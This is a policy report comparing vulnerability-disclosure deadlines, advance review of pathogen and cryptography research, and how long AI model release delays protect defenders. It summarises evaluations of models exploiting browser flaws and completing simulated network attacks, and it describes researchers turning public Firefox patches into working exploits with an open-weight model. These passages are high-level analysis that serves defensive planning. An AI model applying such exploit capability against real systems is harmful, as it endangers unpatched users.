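Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, often long before a patch exists. The rules also restrict publishing details of a flaw before it is fixed and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the maker.

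The concern is that the ministry's reports reach people who want to exploit the flaws. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), published by the Atlantic Council, traced how reports could pass from the ministry's database to organisations linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this largely from the timing, so the evidence is circumstantial, but the incentive is clear. A government that learns of a flaw on day two of a 90-day embargo has up to 88 days to exploit it while almost nobody else can defend against it.

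China has also shown that it expects prompt reports. In November 2021, an Alibaba engineer told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool. The ministry then reportedly suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because Alibaba had not promptly told the government.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower reporting requirement. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report only the flaws they know attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* notes that the act also requires manufacturers to have a coordinated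 disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027.

While the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that governments would collect a list of unpatched flaws that spies could misuse and thieves could steal. The narrow trigger reduces this danger because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw on the list, so secrecy protects users less. But a government could still use a flaw against people the first attacker never targeted.

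### How AI has strained the clocks

The older deadlines were based on the expectation that a flaw would probably stay secret while the maker worked on it. Project Zero no longer expects this, according to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*, because AI models help attackers find the same flaws that defenders have reported. The models can also turn a patch into an exploit so quickly that she suggests treating the delay between the two as zero. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it also has less time to negotiate over each one.

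Project Zero replaced its rule on 13 November 2026. It now publishes 90 days after the report, with no grace period and no extra 30 days for users. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster change and reported that different people were finding the same flaws more often.

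| Policy | Time before publication | If a patch comes first | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Date agreed with the maker | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Details 30 days after the patch | 7 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | No change to the date | Google's separate policy |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | Full details 45 days after the patch | 7 days |
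| Anthropic, reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | Full details 30 days after the patch | 7 days |

The two organisations disagree on two points. Anthropic gives software makers less time to fix severe flaws, while Silvanovich argues that deadlines shouldn't depend on severity because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic also waits after a patch is released before publishing details, so that users have time to install it. Silvanovich considers this delay pointless when attackers can read the patch, and thinks it may give users a false sense of safety. Her argument is strong for attackers with good models but weaker for those without, who would still benefit from a published explanation of the flaw.

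Makers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline could leave unfixed flaws public while they improved their processes. Some might also fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a serious one without, or give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Of the 57 reports in the team's 2026 records that were closed by 3 November, makers had dealt with 36 within 60 days and only 19 within 30. Apple, Samsung and Adobe often needed more than 60 days, whereas the volunteers behind FreeType, a tool for displaying text, fixed each of four flaws within four days.

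Not all open-source projects have that capacity. The maintainers who received Anthropic's reports had acknowledged about 71% of them by 2 November but patched far fewer. Luta Security, a consultancy that advises on disclosure, points out that people still have to check that a fix written by AI doesn't break something else. Many reported findings also turned out to be duplicates of Anthropic's other findings, which is one reason its totals fell in November, according to its *About this dashboard*.

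Public AI services may be a new way for embargoed flaws to leak. In April, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, wrote on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) that maintainers were using these services to write fixes and warnings for flaws still under embargo. Stanley feared that if the services train on those conversations, later users could find the same flaws more easily.

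Anthropic has missed its own 90-day deadline for publishing some findings. It posts a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before revealing the details, so outsiders can later check that the record hasn't been altered. In June VulnCheck used this public list to identify ten findings that had passed the limit without publication, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it had still not published some overdue high- and critical-severity flaws, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. A finder that reports thousands of flaws can't easily carry out its threat to publish them all at the deadline, because doing so would endanger the users it wants to protect.

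Anthropic's new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, therefore allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and more time for unusually complex repairs. Anthropic also tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. This is kinder to volunteers than a rigid schedule, but no deadline applies to flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet reported.

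### Gold Eagle

The US government created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in its June 2026 order to handle the flood of reports. According to the July launch announcement (White House, 2026), Gold Eagle is designed to collect reports of flaws from industry, check them, decide which are most urgent and send repair advice to defenders. It is also meant to stop several organisations from scanning the same software. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) run it with open-source groups and infrastructure companies.

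Gold Eagle's launch announcement sets no deadline comparable to CERT/CC's, and the initiative can't force a software maker to act. The order requires the government to build it "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* reports that it coordinates repairs without ordering them, and that officials hadn't specified who would control it day to day or how they would protect the data.

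Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because sorting reports takes time that maintainers need for fixing vulnerabilities, but the programme does not supply more people to write and test patches.

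GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out that companies also have to be willing to report the flaws they find. The order gives the NSA a role in forming the clearinghouse, and the agency has a conflict of interest because it both repairs flaws and exploits them. This could discourage companies from reporting, and American companies, unlike software makers in China, can decline to report.

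### Reporting a model's abilities like a flaw

Two years before Gold Eagle, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues, proposed a similar system for "dual-use" AI capabilities, which people can use for both protection and harm. Developers and others who found evidence of such a capability would report it to a central coordinator, either voluntarily or because rules required it. The coordinator would pass the important reports to defenders in government and industry, to give them as much time as possible to analyse the danger and respond.

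The early stages of disclosure are similar for software flaws and dangerous AI models. In both cases, someone learns of a danger before the people who have to defend against it, and others are likely to discover it soon. A coordinator can reach organisations that the finder doesn't know, as CERT/CC does with downstream makers. An early warning can also leave out the dangerous details. In its 2025 trial, Project Zero told phone makers that a flaw existed without explaining it. A developer could likewise tell water companies what kind of attack its model can carry out without sharing the model.

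Dangerous AI models differ from ordinary software flaws in how they can be repaired. A software maker can usually fix a flaw with one patch that every user can install. No single maker can fix the problem created by a model that is good at finding flaws, because it affects everyone's software at once. The model can find thousands of separate flaws, and each one needs its own report, patch and deadline.

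A deadline for publishing a software flaw puts pressure on the software's maker, who can avoid embarrassment by fixing it, whereas a release date for a dangerous model puts pressure on hospitals, utilities and volunteer maintainers who did not build the model and may never have heard of the deadline. The model's developer also has a commercial reason to keep the notice period short, while someone who reports a flaw in another company's product usually gains little from publishing a few weeks earlier.

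Spectre and Meltdown are a closer precedent for dangerous AI capabilities than an ordinary software flaw is, because they affected many companies' products, required repairs by several industries, and forced the people who knew about them to choose whom to warn. A coordinator handling reports of dangerous capabilities would face the same choice with every serious report, and would need a list of infrastructure operators and government contacts before the first report arrived.

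## How did advance review work in pathogen research and cryptography?

Governments have asked to see dangerous pathogen and cryptography research before publication, whereas a software maker usually hears about a flaw from someone who already plans to publish it. For pathogen research, the US government now asks before the experiments begin. It made this change after a dispute over two bird flu papers, which reviewers first read when the dangerous viruses already existed.

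### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections. It rarely infected people and didn't spread easily among them, and scientists disagreed about whether it could evolve to spread easily. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to find out. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam gave the virus three mutations, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and this hybrid also spread through the air. Ferrets are a common stand-in for people because the two have similar respiratory systems, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

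Fouchier sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both. On 20 December 2011 NIH announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never before asked a journal to withhold results, and it could not enforce its advice. The journals were willing to comply if the government created a way for scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details.

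Nobody created one. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, most of them flu specialists. They doubted such a system could be ready soon and preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. By then Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. Board members also heard that knowing the mutations could help people who monitor bird flu recognise a dangerous strain. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. Nature published on 2 May and Science on 22 June.

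The board's request delayed one paper by a little over four months and the other by six. The delay gave reviewers time to correct an exaggerated idea of how lethal the Rotterdam virus was, which seems a real gain. Partial publication failed for practical more than scientific reasons, because the board had recommended a restricted circle of readers but there was no one to vet them. Soon the only options were to publish everything or nothing.

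The reviewers' independence was also in dispute. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. Whether or not he was right, NIH had a stake in the board's decision because it had funded both projects and ran the board's office.

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which decided that sending the revised paper to Science, an American journal, was an export of sensitive technology under EU rules. This was an early use of the kind of law that the US Commerce Department later applied to Anthropic's models. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest in April 2012 and got it within days. His employer challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeals court set that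 ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to publish. The licence protected little, because Science had received the first version of the paper months earlier.

### The 60-day pause

While the board was still considering the papers, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. From 20 January 2012, they would stop work on making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, to give governments and the public time to discuss the risks and benefits.

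Governments needed far more than 60 days. The WHO meeting had already supported a longer pause, and the researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013, 369 days after it began. They still asked colleagues who worked in the United States or had American funding to wait until the US government had settled its conditions, which took another month.

The 60-day period was not based on how long several countries would need to write biosafety rules. The researchers were waiting for governments to make a decision, and no government had promised one by a given date. They kept waiting anyway. There were only a few dozen of them, and they knew each other well enough to notice if someone stopped waiting. Many also depended on the same American funder, so anyone who did so risked losing funding as well as reputation.

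### From papers to grants

The board faced this dilemma because it saw the work so late. US policy after 2012 therefore focused on the decision to fund an experiment, when officials can still change the design.

On the first day of the board's March meeting, the government published a policy for "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to check their projects for certain kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 required universities to do the same. In October 2014 the government also stopped new funding for work that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Researchers call this gain-of-function work because it gives an organism a new or stronger trait.

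The pause lasted until December 2017. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how a committee of NIH scientists decided in mid-2016 whether it covered coronavirus experiments proposed for the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Members privately discussed whether the experiments needed stricter scrutiny, then let them proceed without deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group and reads the emails as a critic, but it is undisputed that NIH both funded such research and decided which projects the pause covered.

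The 2017 framework of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, added a second set of reviewers. If an NIH institute wanted to fund a proposal that might create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it was supposed to refer the proposal to a department-level group. That group examined the risks, the benefits and the safety plan before the institute awarded any money.

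NIH referred four projects for review between 2018 and July 2025. According to GAO, researchers changed three or removed parts to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the review group asked for changes but concluded that no safer method could feasibly answer the same question. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins on the dual-use list. These figures don't give a referral rate, because most work on a listed pathogen isn't an attempt to make it more dangerous.

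Four cases in more than seven years is very few, but the count probably understates the system's effect. When the committee at NIH's infectious disease institute found that a proposal needed higher review, the scientists could drop or rewrite the relevant part instead. Experiments discouraged in this way are not counted. NIH may also have missed proposals it should have referred. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS define its terms more consistently and publish more about who sat on the review group, but HHS had done neither by December 2025.

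There is even less evidence on how well laboratories complied. GAO examined agencies' procedures before work begins, so its review doesn't show whether researchers later followed their safety plans. HHS agencies had reported the results of their dual-use reviews to the White House in December 2024 but hadn't published them. GAO asked HHS to release the outcomes of reviews, the safety steps taken and the number of projects. CDC officials thought some of this information could be made public without harm and suggested aggregate figures on proposals reviewed and rejected, taking security and privacy into account.

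### The rules since July 2026

The Biden administration tried to simplify the system in May 2024 by combining the dual-use and pandemic rules in one policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal that had alarmed scientists. Institutions had a year to prepare. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners viewed the policy, write that the government introduced it "and then quickly rescinded" it.

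President Trump began rescinding the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, by signing an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. In a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH said it would end funding for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. NIH also told grant holders to review their own projects.

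The 120-day deadline passed in September with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". The suspension continued, and the replacement policy did not come until 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new policy, says 40 projects were stopped. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the stopped work involved antibodies. The missed deadline did the most harm to the laboratories whose work was stopped, and the officials responsible faced no automatic consequence.

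The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy and the older rules behind it. It drops the list of pathogens and starts from what an experiment might produce.

| Part of the policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Work on any biological agent that could produce one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society. The outcomes include easier spread, resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the return of an extinct pathogen. |
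| First reviewers | The lead researcher, then a committee of at least five experts at the institution |
| Outside reviewer | One independent body for the whole government, which makes a recommendation to the funding agency |
| Time for review | 90 days "to the extent practicable", or 30 days in a declared emergency or for a critical national security need |
| Duty to report | Stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours if funded work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research |
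| Main sanction | Loss of current federal funding and up to five years without new federal life science funding |

The policy bars federal agencies from funding work that aims at one of the seven outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of doing so, if serious harm could follow. Agencies may fund work that only has the potential for such an outcome, after the independent body has reviewed it. For that work, the researcher and the institution's committee must write a full assessment of risks and benefits, including changes to the experiment that keep it outside the funding ban. This is stricter than the 2017 framework, under which reviewers could accept a dangerous method if the question was important and no safer method existed.

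Review depends on the researcher's initial answer. Each applicant must state in writing whether the proposal falls into either group, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Institutions must also confirm that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them, which exposes them to fraud claims over a false statement. The penalties for dishonesty are serious, but they do less to resolve honest disagreement over what "could potentially" happen. The policy excludes outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely, and leaves less clear-cut cases to judgement.

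ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the HHS preparedness agency, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". But Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said in a report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could be applied in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". A spokesman for the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that better laboratories and training would be wiser than a ban. The earlier list of 15 pathogens was easy to apply but missed anything that wasn't on it. The new trigger can cover unlisted pathogens, but many more scientists have to guess whether it applies to their work.

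The 90-day limit is weaker than it looks because the researcher has no grant while waiting for a late decision. If the independent body takes 150 days, the delay works as a temporary refusal. Delays in setting up the system would have a similar effect. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and gave institutions until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. Projects stopped in 2025 were to stay stopped until both the guidance and the body existed, even if agencies missed those deadlines. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed this for its own grants.

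A single body outside the funding agencies answers the complaint that NIH reviews its own projects. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, their names will be public, and it must report on its recommendations every year. But the agencies create the body, and some of its members are officials. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that critics asked who would choose the members. A reviewer can be independent of the scientists and the funder but not of the White House, which has the final say over how agencies implement the policy.

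### Work without a federal grant

Losing federal money is a far greater threat to a university than to a company with private investors. The 2026 policy covers some privately funded work, because any institution that receives federal life science money must check all its life science research and report privately funded work in either group once a year. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, with a warning that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later, which a firm that never intends to apply can ignore.

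The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such work by American organisations would take a new statute. According to PolicyRisk, the 2025 order had given officials 180 days to develop and implement a strategy for research without federal funding. That period ended in November 2025, yet the July 2026 policy still left the subject for a working group to explore. According to AIP's *The Week of August 24, 2026* (2026), draft NIH biosafety rules would cover a wide range of laboratory hazards at any institution with NIH money, whoever paid for the experiment. That would extend the reach of the sanction, but it still would not affect institutions that have no grant to lose.

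The U.S. Congress could extend advance review to research without federal funding, but the main proposal wouldn't. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee sent to the full chamber that September, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. GAO describes it as an independent board that would have to approve federal funding for high-risk work. It would be more independent than a body set up by the funding agencies, but its reach would be limited in much the same way.

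Purely computational work also falls outside the ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a virus, and the review begins only when someone proposes to make it. This is reasonable if making the virus in the laboratory is the hard part. The rule offers less protection as models like Mythos 5 get better at predicting what a genetic change will do, because someone can then send the design outside the institution as a file.

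### Cryptography papers and the NSA

Cryptographers faced a similar request from the NSA 30 years before the bird flu papers, though the agency had much less power over them. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish strong new methods of encryption. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, notice the weaknesses in their own, or learn something useful about American ones. It had reason to consider effects decades ahead, because some of its coding machines dated from soon after the Second World War and it was designing equipment to last until 2030.

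The NSA's relations with researchers started badly. According to Wallerstein (1982), *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the engineers' association IEEE received a letter in 1977 warning that papers at a planned symposium might break the law on arms exports. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The IEEE went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support. The government took no action, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

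The next year the patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no route of appeal. Officials withdrew it in June 1978 after protests.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, a universities' association, formed a group to find a review arrangement acceptable to both the NSA and researchers. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but rejected it. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they couldn't judge how much secrecy the NSA needed, and they expected researchers to cooperate more readily if review was voluntary.

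Under the scheme they proposed, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and could suggest changes, deletions or a delay, explaining its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to submit a paper or accept the NSA's advice. Eight of the nine members agreed to the scheme, and Davida wrote a dissent.

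By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers. It saw a security problem in two, and both times it reached a solution that satisfied everyone involved. For a voluntary program in a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, 46 was a good response. But the program was a limited safeguard, because researchers who expected trouble didn't have to submit their papers. The five-member appeal panel was a sensible idea because the NSA couldn't outvote the other members, although the government chose all five.

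NSA staff disliked getting a paper at the same time as the journal, because the journal's reviewers would have read it by the time the agency objected. They were most afraid of a "blockbuster", a single radical advance that would get through review and do serious damage. A review process that usually works gives little protection against such a paper, or against a single exceptionally dangerous virus or model.

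The government had more control over researchers with federal grants. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, that publishing the likely results of two grant proposals would harm national security. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA encryption, and the NSA offered to discuss funding them itself. The NSF funded Adleman anyway in December, on the condition that he show it any results that might need classification and hold back publication during a review of up to 60 days.

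That last condition makes the deadline in the NSF's clause better designed than the 90-day one in the 2026 pathogen policy. If officials were late, Adleman no longer had to wait, so the consequences of delay fell on the people who could prevent it. Officials could still classify the work if they acted in time.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rivest's employer, objected to the clause. It already sent cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts, and saw no need to promise more. It was also unwilling to let an outside agency control the date of publication. Rivest got a grant with different wording in September 1981, more than a year after the NSA raised its concerns.

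Davida also argued that basic research was hard to distinguish from knowledge that someone could use in a real system, so the NSA might interfere in ordinary mathematics. He feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and that officials would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, similarly saw prior review as the end of mathematicians' freedom from government restraint. Secrecy had drawbacks for security too. Businesses were starting to move money and records electronically, and Wallerstein noted that they needed good encryption to protect themselves from fraud and foreign sabotage.

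The compulsory scheme Davida feared never came, and the voluntary one seems to have lapsed without a formal end. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, soon argued that the voluntary scheme had failed and that Congress should legislate. The scheme had depended on unusual conditions, which Wallerstein listed at the start: there were only a few dozen researchers, mostly colleagues; the NSA understood their work; and problem papers were rare. As companies and foreign universities took up the subject, the researchers were no longer a small group of colleagues. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists publication clauses in grants and NSA review of conference material among the causes of conflict with academics. By then the government was relying mainly on export controls.

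A 1989 case shows how far the NSA's influence extended. Xerox voluntarily sent the agency a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But an outside reviewer already had a copy and gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed government control of cryptography. Gilmore had no government contracts to protect, and he posted the paper on the internet.

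## How much protection does a 30-day or 90-day period buy?

Thirty days is long enough for testers to check a model's main hacking abilities and for a well-staffed company to fix much of its own software. Many hospitals, utilities and volunteer projects would need far more than 90 days. The protection depends on how long tests take, how fast defenders fix their systems, and how soon another developer or an open-weight model has the same capability. It also depends on when defenders get the model, since very little outside government would be fixed during a month when only officials have it.

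### How long tests take

In July 2026, CAISI and AISI showed what testers can do in a week. CAISI (2026) published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the model. The testers asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The testers also gave it ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. It finished the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

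A week was enough for CAISI to establish that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models. But it called the results preliminary, and it estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which left a wide margin of error. Testing safeguards takes longer because it needs repeated rounds, and the private firms that tested GPT-5.6 Sol had more than a month. Thirty days therefore seems enough for a capability test and a few rounds of work on the safeguards, if the testers have working access from the first day.

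### How long repairs take

Mozilla made the fastest large repair on record in 2026. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, after getting Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both better models and the developers' own improved methods for steering models and filtering out false findings. A company with the same model but without those methods would probably have fixed fewer bugs.

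Even Mozilla's fixes don't reach everyone in 30 days. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, because some users are slow to update. Open-source projects are much further behind. By November, they had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, although many of those reports were recent.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) explains why AI has made finding software flaws faster than fixing them. Developers have to check that a patch doesn't conflict with other software, since a bad one can break working systems. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike did this at airports in 2024. The administrators of each affected system then run their own checks and find a time when they can interrupt the service. A hospital or a water company also needs people who can supervise a new AI tool, and training them can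 take years.

Attackers can also use a published fix to build an exploit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *Open-weight models* that it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. With one of these exploits, an attacker could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited a particular website. Counting published patches therefore overstates how many people are safe.

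### How long until others catch up

A rival developer can catch up within weeks. AISI dates both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to April 2026, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who noted that the two were level on a range of hacking benchmarks. But GPT-5.5 is a hosted model with its own safeguards, so its release didn't give attackers the full capability. Releasing an open-weight model would come closer to doing so.

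AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Two newer estimates appear in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October) and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

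| Estimate | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, three newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published November 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |

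AISI regards its July result from simulated networks as weaker evidence than the one from short tasks, because it used fewer networks than tasks. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure. The lag looks shorter still on some individual benchmarks. On CyberGym, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5, which was only two months older. Barry's index deserves more weight than one score that a developer reported for its own model.

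In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3 had not done so by July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 in the autumn, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

The capability also gets cheaper as it spreads. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

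Both 30 and 90 days are shorter than these lags, so a period that begins when a capability first appears will probably end before an open-weight model matches that capability. The protection is shorter for a developer that catches up later. If the lag is five months and a second company reaches the same level after three, only two months remain before anyone can download an equivalent. The last month of a 90-day wait for the second company's model would then serve no purpose.

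### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because we have no reliable figure for how fast organisations in general repair their systems. Suppose that defenders with access to the model fix half of the remaining exposed systems every 30 days. The share still exposed at release is then 0.5 to the power of d/30, where d is the number of days those defenders have had the model. After 30 days 50% remain exposed, after 60 days 25%, and after 90 days 12.5%.

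Suppose that officials get the model first and defenders outside government get only a 13-day preview, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview. About 74% of systems are still exposed at public release, however long officials had the model beforehand.

| Schedule before general availability | Total wait | Days defenders have the model | Still exposed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government only, 30 days | 30 days | 0 | 100% |
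| Government for 30 days, then defenders for 13 | 43 days | 13 | 74% |
| Government and defenders together, 30 days | 30 days | 30 | 50% |
| Government and defenders together, 43 days | 43 days | 43 | 37% |
| Government for 30 days, then defenders for 60 | 90 days | 60 | 25% |
| Government and defenders together, 90 days | 90 days | 90 | 12.5% |

Who gets access first matters as much as how long the period lasts. A 30-day period that defenders share from the start leaves fewer systems exposed than a 43-day period in which defenders wait for the government to finish. Under the US order of June 2026, which gives the government access before other trusted partners, the first 30 days add delay without reducing exposure outside government. Those days can still be useful if officials pass on the flaws they find, or if their tests lead the developer to strengthen the safeguards.

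The result also depends heavily on how fast defenders fix their systems. If they fix only 10% of the remaining systems every 30 days, a 13-day preview leaves 96% exposed and a 90-day preview leaves 73%. Five months after the capability appears, when an open-weight equivalent might arrive, the faster defenders have 3% of their systems left to fix and the slower ones have 59%. Doubling the slower group's repair rate to 20% would leave 51% exposed after 90 days, compared with 66% if the rate stayed at 10% and the wait were extended to 120 days.

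Real repairs are less regular than this. Defenders fix the easy systems first, some old equipment can't be repaired at all, and models keep finding new flaws in newly patched systems. In the example, attackers also get the full capability at release. That is nearly true for published weights, but a hosted model's safeguards will stop some attackers for a while, so an exposed system isn't necessarily in immediate danger.

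### Buying time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that restricting a dangerous capability can only delay its spread. The cost of training the most advanced model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but it can't permanently keep a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid, from everyone else, because ever more people will have the means to reproduce it. Trying to do so would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and become less effective over time.

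Some supporters of open models conclude from this that restrictions are pointless. Toner thinks this ignores the danger, which remains whether or not anyone can contain it. She proposes instead treating the time between the first models with an ability and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, she suggests helping infrastructure operators change their security practices, building new defensive tools into widely used software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening DNA orders, monitoring disease and stockpiling protective equipment.

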